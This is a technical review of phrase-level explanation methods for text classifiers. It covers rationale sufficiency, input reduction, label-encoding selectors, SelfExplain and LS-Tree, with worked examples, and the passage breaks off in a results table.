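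In principle, the search for minimal phrases could use the human phrase ratings in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank instead of the classifier. Carton and colleagues do something similar to make rationales from the treebank. They keep a phrase if its sentiment is stronger than that of anything inside it.

Suppose people rated "dull" −1, "incredibly dull" −2 and "It's just incredibly dull" −2 on a scale from −2 to 2. The rule keeps "incredibly dull" because it is the shortest phrase with the full strength of the sentiment. "Dull" alone is weaker, and the rest of the sentence adds nothing to the rating.

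A simple fix for the rule's trouble with reversals is to select the smallest constituents that the classifier scores in the same direction as the whole sentence and nearly as strongly. In a negative review, this would select "not very good" and ignore the "very good" inside it.

The treebank rationales aren't minimal for the text as a whole, since they include every phrase with strong sentiment. Carton and colleagues checked human rationales for redundancy by deleting random words and measuring how quickly sufficiency worsened. It worsened slowly on the three single-text tasks (the treebank, full movie reviews and attacks in Wikipedia comments) and quickly on three tasks where the classifier had to relate two texts, such as a claim and a passage. Several words in a review often make the same point, so a shorter phrase can replace the full rationale, while words that link a claim to a passage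 are harder to leave out.

### Sufficiency, accuracy and learning

A rationale can lower the classifier's confidence without lowering its accuracy. Carton and colleagues trained RoBERTa on full texts and tested it on human rationales alone. On reading-comprehension questions, the label's probability fell by an average of 0.15, yet accuracy rose. On the sentiment treebank, the probability fell by almost the same amount, but accuracy fell too. When the model could also be trained on rationales, using them alone beat using the full text on four of the six datasets. A strict threshold could therefore reject a phrase that would help the classifier get the right answer.

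The same experiments showed that sufficiency kept changing during training even after accuracy had settled. Two saved versions of one classifier could be equally accurate but have different minimal phrases for the same sentence.

Kamp and colleagues (2025) investigated whether classifiers learn more from rationales with better sufficiency. They fine-tuned BERT, ModernBERT and two small generative models, Pythia and GPT-Neo, on six datasets, training them to attend to the words in human rationales. Average performance improved in only 6 to 8 of 14 versions of the tasks, depending on the model. In one clear success, BERT's F1 score for detecting arguments rose by 14% on unfamiliar topics, compared with 1% on familiar ones.

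Good sufficiency didn't predict these gains. Across datasets, the correlation for BERT was −0.49, which is in the expected direction but far from significant with six data points. Looking at individual texts, Kamp and colleagues found that classifiers tended to be right more often when the rationale had poor sufficiency. This is partly because they measure the probability of the correct label, which can fall by 0.6 only if it started at 0.6 or higher. With two labels, a probability that high means the classifier was right about the full text.

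They propose calling the score *contextual impact*, because it depends on how the rest of the text interacts with the rationale. A low score for a phrase means that the rest of the sentence adds little to the prediction, but it doesn't show that the phrase would be a good example for training another classifier.

Their hate-speech data also gives some evidence about length, because several people annotated each text. For all four models, sufficiency was better when the rationale included every word anyone marked than when it included only the words everyone marked. The longer rationales also mostly helped more in training.

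### How much people need to see

A phrase sufficient for a classifier may be too short for a person. In *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022) built LimitedInk, a BERT-based classifier that selects a rationale of any requested length and classifies the text from that rationale alone. They took 100 movie reviews that LimitedInk had labeled correctly and showed people its rationales, which contained between 10% and 50% of each review's words. For comparison, they showed people random selections of the same length, which, like LimitedInk's, tended to consist of consecutive words.

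Shen and colleagues asked 110 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to guess whether each review was positive or negative and to rate their confidence. They never showed a worker the same review at two lengths, and they replaced the hidden text with ellipses of random length so that workers couldn't tell how much was missing.

With 10% of the review, people guessed the label correctly 61% of the time from LimitedInk's rationales and 63% of the time from random words. The difference is small enough to be chance, since each figure comes from roughly 600 guesses, but the rationales clearly gave no advantage at that length. These are the F1 scores for negative reviews:

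| Share of the review | LimitedInk | Random words |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| 30% | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| 40% | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 0.78 | 0.70 |

Shen and colleagues suggest that people have most of the information they need at around 40%. The evidence is weaker for positive reviews, where the F1 score rose from 0.81 at 40% to 0.85 at 50%.

These percentages shouldn't become a rule for parse trees. Reviews in this dataset average 774 words according to Carton and colleagues, so 10% of a typical review is about 77 words, longer than almost any single phrase, while 10% of a 19-word treebank sentence is about two words. The study also used only one dataset and one system, and it included no reviews that the system had labeled wrongly, where an explanation may be most useful. Guessing the label tests whether a rationale is informative to people, which is closer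 to plausibility than to faithfulness.

The study shows that a classifier can classify correctly from text that is of little use to people. LimitedInk had classified all 100 reviews correctly, but people did no better with its shortest rationales than with random words.

### Nonsense that keeps the label

Feng and colleagues studied an extreme version of this problem in recurrent networks, using a procedure called *input reduction*. It repeatedly deletes the word that matters least to the prediction and stops just before the prediction changes. The remaining words were often nonsense, although they should have been the essential ones. On average, questions about a paragraph shrank to 2.3 words, and in a test of whether a second sentence follows from a first, the second sentence shrank to 1.5 words. They report similar results for sentiment analysis.

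The predictions never changed, but people could no longer do the tasks. Their F1 score on the questions about paragraphs fell from 81 to 32. When asked to choose between the reduced questions and versions with random words deleted, they chose each about half the time.

One question, "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", was about a paragraph that gave practice sites for two teams. The first word removed was "Broncos", the only word that identified the team. The model still gave the right answer, and its confidence stayed around 0.9 as more words were removed, down to "Where did practice Super?"

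Feng and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence. Ordinary training doesn't teach a model to be uncertain about meaningless input. They fine-tuned the models to spread their probability more evenly over the possible answers when the input was a nonsense remnant. Accuracy on normal questions hardly changed, but the average reduced question grew to 5.0 words. The Tesla question was now reduced to "spend Astor money on?" instead of "did", and people's F1 score on the reduced questions rose from 32 to 52.

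A parse tree rules out some of these nonsensical phrases. "Where did practice Super" isn't a constituent of the original question, so a tree-based search would never test it. But every single word is a constituent, so the tree doesn't rule out meaningless one-word phrases such as "did". Requiring at least two words would exclude them, but it would also exclude good one-word explanations such as "boring". Training the classifier to be uncertain about fragments addresses the cause more directly.

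*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) gives some evidence that longer pieces of text are better than isolated words. It tested explanations of the language model T5, using sentence pairs in which one sentence may contradict or follow from the other. On its sufficiency scale, where lower is better, highlighted words scored 4.85, randomly chosen spans of words scored 2.62, and interacting spans scored 1.00. Much of the improvement therefore came from using spans at all, perhaps because they contain more words, rather than from choosing the right ones.

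### Selections that reveal the label

A short rationale can also suffice because the choice of words reveals the label. This can happen when one network selects the words and another learns to predict the label from them, as in Lei and colleagues' design. Suppose the selector picks "the" when it classifies a film review as positive and "of" when it classifies one as negative. The predictor soon learns this code and becomes highly accurate, even though neither word describes the film.

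*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this with images of handwritten digits. A system called L2X identified the digit with 96% accuracy when its predictor was given only one pixel. The pixel's position can convey the digit if the selector uses a different position for each one, even though the pixel's value contains too little information to do so.

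They also prove that this is the best strategy under common conditions. If the input fully determines the label, and there are at least as many words or pixels as labels, an optimal selector that is penalized for each selection will choose at most one word or pixel. The same penalty can lead the selector to omit evidence that determines which other evidence matters. For example, in a text that reviews two films, the title in the heading might determine which paragraph is relevant. The selector can read the title, pick the right paragraph and leave the title out of the rationale.

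Similar codes can appear by accident. In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) trained a selector to choose about 10% of a beer review, without rewarding it for useful choices. A predictor trained on these nearly random selections reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews. A classifier trained on full reviews reached only about 58% on the same selections, so the selected words contained little evidence. In one example, a fully trained system chose a period as the rationale for a positive review.

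Requiring the selector to choose a constituent hardly stops it from encoding the label in its choice. A 20-word sentence has up to 39 constituents, so the choice could signal as many as 39 labels, and a sentiment classifier needs only two. For example, the selector could choose "the film" to signal positive and "the cast" to signal negative. Both phrases are grammatical, which makes this code harder to notice than one that selects a lone period.

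To detect a selector that encodes the label in its choice of words, Jethani and colleagues use a separate model that never learned the code. They train this model on randomly chosen parts of the input and check whether it can predict the label from the selections. Methods like STEP already have some protection, because they explain a classifier that was trained without a selector.

A phrase can pass the sufficiency test by luck, like STEP's accidental one-word explanations of tweets. It therefore helps to report how many of a text's neutral phrases also pass. If "the" and "of the" pass, then "a dull script" passing is very weak evidence that it explains the classifier's decision.

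### Phrases that language models quote

A language model can quote the part of a text that led to its answer, without a parser or a search. Elbakian and Carton (2025), in *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning*, prompted GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro to quote such evidence on five datasets. On three of them, less than 5% of the models' attempts failed to produce a genuine quotation. On long medical articles, the failure rate was 40% for GPT-4 Turbo and 25% for Gemini.

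They also measured how accurately the models labeled a text from the evidence alone, and with the evidence removed. The evidence in this test was what human annotators had marked, rather than what the models had quoted. These are GPT-4's accuracies:

| Task | Full text | Evidence alone | Evidence removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 0.893 | 0.827 | 0.663 |
| Checking scientific claims | 0.843 | 0.907 | 0.633 |
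| Personal attacks | 0.777 | 0.917 | 0.533 |

On two tasks, GPT-4 did better with the evidence alone than with the full text. This may be because the evidence contained less irrelevant text, but the selection could also have revealed the label. Annotators marked nothing in comments without an attack, so if the test included those comments, the lack of evidence was a strong clue that there was no attack. The results suggest that short extracts can be enough for a language model, but they don't show that the quotations a model selects itself are enough.

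*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tests models' explanations of their own decisions by having them edit a text to reverse the decision. Larger models succeeded more often, and their edits matched human rationales more closely. Guiding the models with rationales produced smaller edits that agreed better with people but were less faithful. A short quotation that seems sensible could likewise misrepresent the reasons for a model's decision.

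Training can make one-word explanations more faithful. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) trained models to give such explanations, and their explanations also became more faithful when there was no word limit. Among explanations with the same number of words, the improvement was consistent only for models that listed the important words, not for those that blanked out or edited words in the text.

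*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing faithfulness tests don't suit explanations of this kind, partly because asking for an explanation can change how well the model performs. The explanation may then be for a prediction the model would not otherwise have made. Elbakian and Carton found that asking for an explanation made little difference on three of their datasets and improved accuracy on the two with the longest documents.

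To test a quotation directly, researchers could give it to the model in a new conversation, with the same choice of labels and no mention of the original text. If the quotation is sufficient, the model should choose its original label more often than it does when given other phrases of the same length from the same text. A parse tree could supply those phrases. It could also supply the smaller constituents inside the quotation, to check whether a shorter quotation would have been enough.

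## SelfExplain, a classifier trained to give phrases as reasons

Rajagopal, Balachandran and colleagues (2021), in *SELFEXPLAIN*, trained a classifier and its explanations together, whereas most of the methods so far explain a classifier that already exists. They added two layers to each of two language models, RoBERTa and XLNet. The local layer ranks the phrases in the input, and the global layer retrieves related phrases from the training data. In their example, the local layer gives "the good soup" and "good" as reasons for a positive label, and the global layer adds "great food" and "excellent taste".

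### Scoring the phrases in the input

A parser first builds a constituency tree, and every non-terminal node (any node above the words) supplies a phrase. The printed explanations include single words such as "good", so part-of-speech tags seem to count as non-terminal nodes.

The language model then reads the whole sentence and produces a vector *h* for each word. SelfExplain represents a phrase by the average of its words' vectors. For the whole sentence, it uses the vector of a special marker token that stands for the entire input. Calling these vectors *u_j* for phrase *j* and *u_S* for the sentence:

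```
u_j = average of h over the words in phrase j
l_Y = softmax(W_y · g(u_S) + b_y)
```

Here *l_Y* holds the probabilities of the labels, *W_y* and *b_y* are weights that the model learns, and *g* replaces negative numbers with zero. The label depends only on *u_S*.

The local layer compares each phrase with the sentence:

```
t_j = g(u_j) − g(u_S)
s_j = softmax(W_v · t_j + b_v)
r_j = l_Y[c] − s_j[c]
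```

The label *c* is the one the classifier predicted, and *r_j* is the phrase's relevance. Rajagopal and colleagues describe *s_j* as the label probabilities without the phrase, which would make *r_j* a kind of removal score. Suppose the film sentence has a 0.95 probability of being negative. If the negative probability in *s_j* is 0.35 for "is not very interesting" and 0.90 for "The film", the phrases' relevance scores are 0.60 and 0.05. SelfExplain computes all the scores from one pass through the language model, while computing true removal scores requires a new pass for every phrase.

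### What the local score measures

The formula doesn't match that description. Taking the phrase out of the sentence would mean subtracting the phrase's vector from the sentence's, but *t_j* subtracts the sentence's vector from the phrase's. Joshi, Balachandran and colleagues (2022), in *Unsupervised Keyphrase Extraction via Interpretable Neural Networks*, repeat both the formula and the description for INSPECT, a successor that scores noun phrases. The reversed subtraction does little harm in itself, because the model can learn *W_v* with the opposite signs.

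A more serious problem is that training never compares *s_j* with the classifier's output when the phrase is removed. It adjusts the local layer so that a weighted sum of the *s_j* values predicts the correct label. But if *s_j* described the sentence without its most important phrase, it should often predict the wrong label. Training therefore discourages the differences that the relevance score is supposed to detect.

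The score could even work backwards. Suppose the layer learns to make *s_j* the label that the phrase itself suggests. A phrase that supports the prediction then has a high *s_j* and a low relevance, while a phrase that contradicts it has a high relevance. Two of the printed examples fit this pattern:

| Sentence | Predicted label | Top local phrases |
|---|---|---|
| suffers from the lack of a compelling or comprehensible narrative. | negative | "comprehensible", "the lack of" |
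| corny, schmaltzy and predictable, but still manages to be kind of heart warming, nonetheless. | positive | "corny, schmaltzy", "of heart" |

Most of the other examples don't fit it. The top phrases for a sentence about "an utterly charming french comedy" include "utterly charming", and those for "it treats women like idiots" include "like idiots".

Context may also explain why SelfExplain gave "comprehensible" as a reason. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Pinter and colleagues, 2020) points out that in a transformer, the vector for one word may contain information from any other word in the text. By the last layer, the vector for "comprehensible" can reflect the word "lack", five words earlier. SelfExplain may therefore have correctly treated "comprehensible" as part of a complaint, but the reader sees only a word of praise. Averaging the vectors doesn't remove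 this information, so even the vector for "The film" could contain enough information about the sentence to predict a negative label.

STEP would probably reject "comprehensible", because it gives the classifier the word alone. SelfExplain avoids testing fragments out of context, but its phrases then have context that the explanation doesn't show. The parse tree for this sentence contains a better explanation, the constituent "the lack of a compelling or comprehensible narrative".

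### Phrases from the training data

The global layer stores every phrase in the training data. It represents each phrase by a vector *q*, the average of its words' vectors from the model's embedding layer. It then retrieves the *K* phrases whose vectors have the highest cosine similarity to *u_S*. Rajagopal and colleagues used *K* = 5 and *K* = 10. Training changes the phrase vectors, so the system recomputes them periodically.

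Each of the two layers also makes its own prediction of the label:

```
global:  l_G = softmax(W_u · g(sum of w_k · q_k) + b_u)
local:   l_L = sum of w_j · s_j, over all phrases
               except the whole sentence
```

The training loss combines these predictions with the main one:

```
loss = L_Y + α · L_G + β · L_L
```

Each *L* is a cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the output gives to the correct label. In the main experiments, α and β were both 0.1. If the main output gives the correct label a probability of 0.95, the global output 0.90 and the local output 0.80, the loss is 0.051 + 0.1 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 0.223, or about 0.084. The main output contributes most of this loss, but the other two also affect how the language model represents words and phrases.

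With XLNet on the two-label version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST-2), agreement with the main output, measured by F1, was 96.6% for the local output and 100% for the global output. Rajagopal and colleagues take this to confirm that the phrases lead to the same predictions. But high agreement is unsurprising because all three outputs learn from the same correct labels. With only two labels, even two unrelated classifiers with this one's accuracy of 94.6% must agree on at least 89% of texts.

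Agreement also doesn't mean that the phrases determine the label. Deleting both layers after training would leave every label the same. In Lei and colleagues' design, by contrast, the predictor receives only the selected words. SelfExplain is "self-explaining" because it learns to produce explanations during training, but it doesn't have to use them to classify.

### Accuracy

Adding the layers raised RoBERTa's accuracy on SST-2 from 94.8% to 95.1%, and XLNet's from 93.4% to 94.6%. These figures are for the development set, which has 872 sentences, so RoBERTa classified about three more sentences correctly and XLNet about ten more. Rajagopal and colleagues tried several values of α and β and reported the best, which could account for RoBERTa's gain. When only one of the two layers was added, RoBERTa's accuracy stayed at 94.8%.

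The other four datasets covered five-level sentiment, question types at two levels of detail, and whether a sentence is subjective. With *K* = 5, the changes ranged from a loss of 0.2 points to a gain of 1.4. The layers slowed XLNet's training by only about 9%.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) later reported less favorable results in *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery*, which tested SelfExplain with RoBERTa on seven datasets, including film reviews, news and tweets. SelfExplain was less accurate than ordinary RoBERTa on six of them, by 0.1 to 1.6 points, and 0.1 points more accurate on the seventh. Together, the two studies suggest that SelfExplain's explanations have only a small effect on accuracy and can either raise or lower it.

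### Testing explanations with a new classifier

To find out whether the phrases are sufficient, Rajagopal and colleagues used a procedure called FRESH, which Jain and colleagues had developed as a way of building classifiers:

1. Train a classifier on full texts and use it to score the words.
2. Extract a short snippet from each text according to the scores.
3. Train a new classifier on the snippets alone, and test it on snippets from new texts.

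Rajagopal and colleagues replaced the snippets with SelfExplain's phrases. They used at most two phrases, limited to 20% of the input's length, or three words for a 19-word sentence.

| What the new classifier receives | Score on SST-2 |
|---|---|
| Phrases retrieved from the training data | 0.93 |
| Full text | 0.90 |
| Local phrases | 0.84 |
| Words or spans chosen by attention | 0.81 |
| Words chosen by Lei and colleagues' method | 0.74 |
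| Spans chosen by gradients | 0.70 |

Unlike the classifier in the usual sufficiency test, the new classifier was trained on fragments. Its score is evidence of how well the explanations predict the label, but it doesn't show that SelfExplain's own classifier relied on them. In Jain and colleagues' system, FRESH, the snippet is a faithful explanation of the new classifier because it is that classifier's only input, but they acknowledge that FRESH can't readily explain why it selected that snippet.

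The local phrases' lead over attention is hard to interpret for other reasons. Rajagopal and colleagues' scores for the full text and the older methods are identical to those Jain and colleagues had published, but they are labeled accuracy instead of macro F1. The two measures should be close here because the labels are balanced. The difference in training data may matter more, since Jain and colleagues trained on 6,920 sentences, while Rajagopal and colleagues list 68,222 training texts for SST-2.

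The treebank has only 11,855 sentences, so most of those 68,222 texts must be phrases with their own human labels. SelfExplain was therefore probably trained directly on whether phrases are positive or negative, an advantage it wouldn't have on most datasets.

Lei and colleagues' method also varied between runs, scoring from 0.47 to 0.84 with an average of 0.74. Its best run matched the score of SelfExplain's local phrases.

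### How retrieved phrases can beat the full text

SelfExplain processes the entire review before it chooses phrases from other reviews, and it is trained to choose phrases that predict the label. The retrieved phrases can therefore encode SelfExplain's own decision, just as a selector's choice of words can. This makes it possible for a few words from other reviews to predict a review's sentiment better than the review itself does.

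The phrases don't even need to have the right meaning. Rajagopal and colleagues print 13 examples from their best SST-2 model, and in six of them, the retrieved phrases seem to express the opposite sentiment to the sentence:

| Sentence | Retrieved phrases |
|---|---|
| very bad. | "held my interest precisely", "intriguing, observant", "held my interest" |
| nervous breakdowns are not entertaining. | "mesmerizing portrait" |
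| offers much to enjoy and a lot to mull over … | "feel like you ate a reeses without the peanut butter" |
| it haunts, horrifies, startles and fascinates; it is impossible to look away. | "feel like you ate a reeses without the peanut butter" |

The table of examples doesn't include the predicted labels, so the model may have misclassified some of these sentences, though it's unlikely to have misclassified most, given its 95% accuracy. The complaint about the missing peanut butter appears with two positive sentences. If that happened regularly, a new classifier could learn to predict "positive" from that phrase and score well, even though a reader wouldn't see why a complaint should indicate a positive sentence.

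Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, warn that retraining can reward explanations that encode the label in this way. They also prove that parts of a text chosen without access to the correct label can't predict the label better on average than the full text does, provided that the predictions use the true probabilities. Their proof is about parts of the input, but the same reasoning applies to retrieved phrases, because after training the input determines which phrases the system retrieves.

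The score of 0.93 therefore suggests that the full-text classifier was not making the best use of the text. That classifier was a small BERT model, and Jain and colleagues had trained only its top two layers. SelfExplain used stronger language models, which were about 95% accurate on full sentences. Its retrieved phrases conveyed most, but not all, of the information those models had extracted.

With a real classifier, snippets from the text itself can also score slightly higher than the full text. In *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification with Robustness Improvement* (2023), the FRESH procedure scored 97.1 on Yelp reviews, compared with 96.9 for the full text. Leaving out distracting words may have helped, but those snippets were part of the review. A retrieved phrase that doesn't appear in the review can't be evidence in it, and at most shows which training phrases the model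 represents in a similar way.

A simple check would be to give the retrieved phrases to people, or to a sentiment classifier never trained on SelfExplain's output. Either would almost certainly label "held my interest" as positive, so the code would stop working.

### What people made of the explanations

Fourteen graduate students in computer science judged explanations for 50 sentences from SST-2. They compared SelfExplain with a saliency method, which highlights individual words, and with influence functions, which identify the training examples that most affected a prediction. SelfExplain did 32% better at adequately justifying the prediction, and 29% better than the best alternative at being understandable. It also had the highest average rating for trust.

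These are measures of plausibility, and phrases have an advantage in such comparisons because they are easier to read. When Jain and colleagues showed people randomly chosen parts of movie reviews, passages of consecutive words scored 3.80 on a five-point readability scale, and scattered words scored 2.07. Passages that FRESH had selected scored 3.88, hardly better than the random passages. SelfExplain's judges may have preferred phrases to highlighted words because they were easier to read, whether or not they were the right phrases.

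In a second study, three judges predicted the model's decisions on 16 sentences. For each label, the model was right on half the sentences and wrong on the other half, so a judge who always gave the true sentiment would predict the model's decision correctly only half the time. The explanations improved the judges' predictions by an average of 22%, which is three or four sentences if that means percentage points. This test is closer to what an explanation is for, but very small. The explanations could also have helped just by revealing the predicted label, since both layers are trained to predict it.

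### Removing the top phrase

The best evidence for the local layer comes from deleting phrases. Rajagopal and colleagues removed the phrases that the layer ranked highest from 50 SST-2 sentences. The classifier's accuracy fell by about 14%, or roughly seven sentences, and human annotators' accuracy fell by 7%. Removing phrases that contradict the label should make the classifier more accurate, so such phrases probably don't usually get the highest relevance scores.

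However, the test has no control that removes random phrases of the same length, which would also have lowered accuracy somewhat, especially in short sentences. "Unflinchingly bleak and desperate" became "unflinch", which isn't a complete word, and the label changed from negative to positive. Another label changed from positive to negative when only "the acting" was removed from a sentence that still described the costumes, music, cinematography and sound as "all astounding". The broken grammar may have caused this change, since the remaining text began with a comma.

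### A small edit

Rajagopal and colleagues also show how the top phrases change when the wording changes slightly. For "it's a very charming and often affecting journey", the top local phrases were "often affecting" and "very charming". Without "very" and with "of people" added at the end, the sentence's top local phrases were "of people" and "charming and often affecting".

The retrieved phrases were the same for both sentences, which Rajagopal and colleagues present as a sign of stability. But the local explanation of the second sentence starts with "of people", which has no obvious sentiment. Part of the change is unavoidable, because "very charming" is no longer in the text and "of people" is new, but that doesn't explain why "of people" should rank first.

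One pair of sentences doesn't show how often this happens. In *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021) measured it for two other models, which select words from a text and classify it using only those words. They replaced single words in treebank sentences with synonyms, such as "story" with "narrative", and kept the cases where the predicted label stayed the same. The selected words changed in 33.5% of these cases for one model and 22.6% for the other. For the less stable model, over 70% of the changes involved words other than the one replaced. The same test would work on SelfExplain, by checking whether its top phrase stays in the same place in the tree.

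### Later models that classify through phrases

One way to keep outside context out of a phrase's vector is to build the vector only from the words in the phrase. *A Multi-Grained Self-Interpretable Symbolic-Neural Model For Single/Multi-Labeled Text Classification* (Hu, Kong and Tu, 2023) does this with a network that learns a binary tree from raw text. The network combines word vectors into phrase vectors from the bottom up, so the vector for "very interesting" can't contain any information about "not".

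The labels also come from the phrases themselves. Each node gets a probability for every label, plus probabilities for "no label" and "look further down". To classify a text, the system starts at the root, stops wherever it finds a label or "no label", and otherwise continues to both children. In training, the probability *Y* that a label turns up at a node or somewhere below it is:

```
Y = P(label) + P(look further) × [1 − (1 − Y_left)(1 − Y_right)]
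```

Suppose the root of the film sentence has a 0.2 probability of "negative" and 0.7 of "look further", and *Y* is 0.1 for "The film" and 0.9 for the verb phrase. Then *Y* for the sentence is 0.2 + 0.7 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.1), or about 0.84, and most of it comes from the verb phrase. But if the root is labeled "negative", the explanation is the whole sentence.

This model was 89.9% accurate on SST-2, compared with 89.5% for a BERT model that Hu and colleagues trained on the same fairly small collection of text. They also tried averaging BERT's word vectors over the phrases from a standard parser, much as SelfExplain does. That version was 89.1% accurate on SST-2, but its F1 was only 80.1 on navigation commands, which often have several labels. Building the phrase vectors from the bottom up with the same parser gave an F1 of 88.9. One reason for the difference may be that averaging lets context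 from the rest of the sentence leak into the phrase vectors, which makes it harder to tell which phrase carries which label.

Hu and colleagues also ran a test with a known right answer, which was never done for SelfExplain. They inserted a string of four meaningless tokens into some training sentences and made the label depend entirely on the string. The model assigned the correct label to the inserted string every time. When they ranked all the tokens by importance for SST-2, the inserted tokens made up 87% to 95% of the top four, depending on how long training had lasted. With integrated gradients on BERT, they made up 57% to 73%.

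Some short phrases can't be labeled correctly when context is kept out, so Hu and colleagues also offer a version that passes information back down the tree. This version handled commands with several intentions better, but its results on SST-2 were less consistent in the test with inserted tokens, ranging from 77% to 99%.

Sun and colleagues dropped the parser. Their model learns 20 concepts, measures how strongly each appears in the text, and computes the label from those 20 numbers alone. The explanation is therefore a necessary step in the classification, which it isn't in SelfExplain. During training, a language model checks whether each concept makes sense. Sun and colleagues argue that concepts learned without this guidance are hard for people to understand, but they left SelfExplain out of their human comparisons because each of its concepts is a single piece of text that can't be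 summarized further.

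## Negation, contrast and other effects between phrases

A list of phrases can show which parts of a text support its label without showing how those parts relate. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank labels the complete review "Funny but perilously slight" as positive. STEP would probably return "Funny" and drop "perilously slight", so the reader wouldn't see that the reviewer contrasted the two. Returning both phrases doesn't solve the problem. "The cast is wonderful but the script is dull" and "The script is dull but the cast is wonderful" contain the same two clauses, but the first sounds like a complaint and the second more like a recommendation.

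In sentences of the form "A but B", the clause after "but" usually affects the overall sentiment more. *Harnessing Deep Neural Networks with Logic Rules* (2016) trained classifiers with the rule that the sentiment of the whole sentence should match that of B. *Towards Symbolic XAI* (2024) reports that a classifier was 84.63% accurate on 410 such sentences and 84.39% accurate when it used only the clause after "but", a difference of one sentence. But the test seems to include only sentences whose second clause agrees with the label, so it can't show how often the rule fails. The rule fails for "Funny but perilously slight", which is labeled positive even though the criticism comes last.

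*SentiBERT* (2020) uses a stricter test, which counts "X but Y" as correct only if the classifier labels X, Y and the whole phrase correctly. A classifier that ignores everything before "but" would fail this test.

### Measuring an interaction

An *interaction* is the part of a phrase's effect that is not the sum of the effects of its parts. Suppose a classifier gives an empty text a raw score of 0 for the negative label, "not" a score of 1, "good" −2, and "not good" 2. The two words add up to −1, but the phrase scores 2, so the interaction is 3. If the empty text has a score of its own, the formula needs a fourth term:

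```
interaction = m(both) − m(first alone) − m(second alone) + m(empty)
```

*Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) uses the same pattern of alternating signs, with one term for each way of including or leaving out the two parts.

The interaction between two phrases depends on whether it is computed from raw scores or probabilities. If the empty text has a raw score of 0, and two criticisms add 2 each and 4 together, they don't interact on the raw scale. In a two-label classifier, these scores correspond to probabilities of 0.50 for the empty text, 0.88 for each criticism alone and 0.98 for both. The interaction is now 0.98 − 0.88 − 0.88 + 0.50 = −0.28, only because a probability can't rise above 1.

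A single number also can't show what kind of interaction it is. Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, studied this for tables of data, but the problem is the same for phrases. In these invented examples, the scores are changes in the probability of the predicted label:

| Word and context | Alone | In context | Interaction | Other words alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dull" in "The plot is dull and the acting is awful" | 0.45 | 0.02 | −0.43 | 0.45 |
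| "brilliant" in "Four thieves hatch a brilliant plan" | 0.45 | 0.02 | −0.43 | 0.00 |

"Dull" adds little because "awful" already provides the same evidence, while "brilliant" adds little because it describes the plan rather than the film. Oh calls the first case *redundant* and the second *gated*, and tells them apart by checking what the other features achieve without the one in question. In tests with known answers, this check identified the two cases with about 0.75 accuracy, while interaction values alone scored 0. Another of Oh's categories, *reversed*, fits negation, as when "very interesting" counts toward the negative label because it follows "not".

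### How LS-Tree works

Chen and Jordan's 2019 method, LS-Tree, looks for interactions at every node of a constituency tree. It runs the classifier on each node's words, with padding in place of the rest, and then finds the word scores ψ that come closest to explaining all the results by simple addition:

```
v(S) = f(S) − f(empty)

minimize over ψ:
    sum over nodes S of [ v(S) − sum of ψ_i for words i in S ]²
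```

Here *f* is the log probability of the label. The "LS" stands for least squares, because the fit minimizes the squared errors.

For simplicity, this example uses the raw scores above as the values of *v*. The tree for "not good" has three nodes, with values of 1 for "not", −2 for "good" and 2 for the whole phrase. No pair of word scores matches all three. The closest fit is 2 for "not" and −1 for "good", which is off by 1 at each node.

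To measure the interaction at "not good", LS-Tree refits the word scores without that node. They return to 1 and −2, so including the phrase had raised each word's score by 1. The *signed* interaction score adds these changes, giving 2. The *absolute* score is the Euclidean distance between the two sets of word scores, √2 or about 1.41, and ignores whether scores rose or fell. Both are adapted from Cook's distance, which measures how much one data point influences a regression.

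Longer phrases complicate this. Suppose the text is "was not good", where "was" scores 0 and the whole phrase scores 2. If LS-Tree left out only "not good", the larger phrase would still include the effect of the negation, and the signed score would fall from 2 to 0.375. Chen and Jordan therefore remove all of a node's ancestors from both fits, which restores the score to 2.

This prevents the phrases above a node from affecting its score, but not the phrases below it. In this example, "was" contributes nothing, so "was not good" has no interaction beyond the one inside "not good". LS-Tree still gives "was not good" a signed score of 0.625, because adding up word scores can't fully account for "not good", and the same error recurs in the larger phrase. A moderate score high in the tree may therefore come from a negation further down.

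The number of classifier runs grows linearly with the length of the text. The number of algebraic operations grows with the cube of the length, because LS-Tree updates each node's fit from its parent's instead of starting again. For a 326-word review, that is on the order of 35 million operations, far less computation than running BERT up to 651 times.

### The link to the Banzhaf value

The *Banzhaf value* comes from the study of voting power. Applied to text, it is the average change in the score from adding a word to each possible selection of the other words. Adding "not" to an empty selection raises the score by 1, and adding it to "good" raises the score by 4, so the Banzhaf value of "not" is 2.5. For "good", the changes are −2 and 1, so the value is −0.5. Shapley values average the same kind of change but weight the selections by size. With only two words, Banzhaf and Shapley values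 are identical.

Chen and Jordan present LS-Tree as an extension of the Banzhaf value to cases where the classifier has scored only the phrases in a tree. In effect, LS-Tree assumes that the words in any other selection don't interact, and scores that selection as the sum of its words' scores. According to their theorem, LS-Tree and the Banzhaf value agree when the classifier has scored every selection.

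The "not good" example contradicts this. Its tree contains every selection except the empty one, whose value is 0 by definition, but LS-Tree gives 2 and −1 instead of 2.5 and −0.5. The agreement requires a constant term in the fit, which the printed formula lacks. The experiments don't rely on the theorem, but LS-Tree scores shouldn't be reported as Banzhaf values.

### Results for "not" and "but"

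Chen and Jordan applied LS-Tree to four sentiment classifiers: a linear bag-of-words model, which just adds up word weights, a convolutional network (CNN), an LSTM and BERT. They used SST and reviews from IMDB and Yelp. For each text, they correlated the LS-Tree word scores with the linear model's weights for the same words:

| Classifier | SST | IMDB | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 0.591 | 0.442 | 0.683 |
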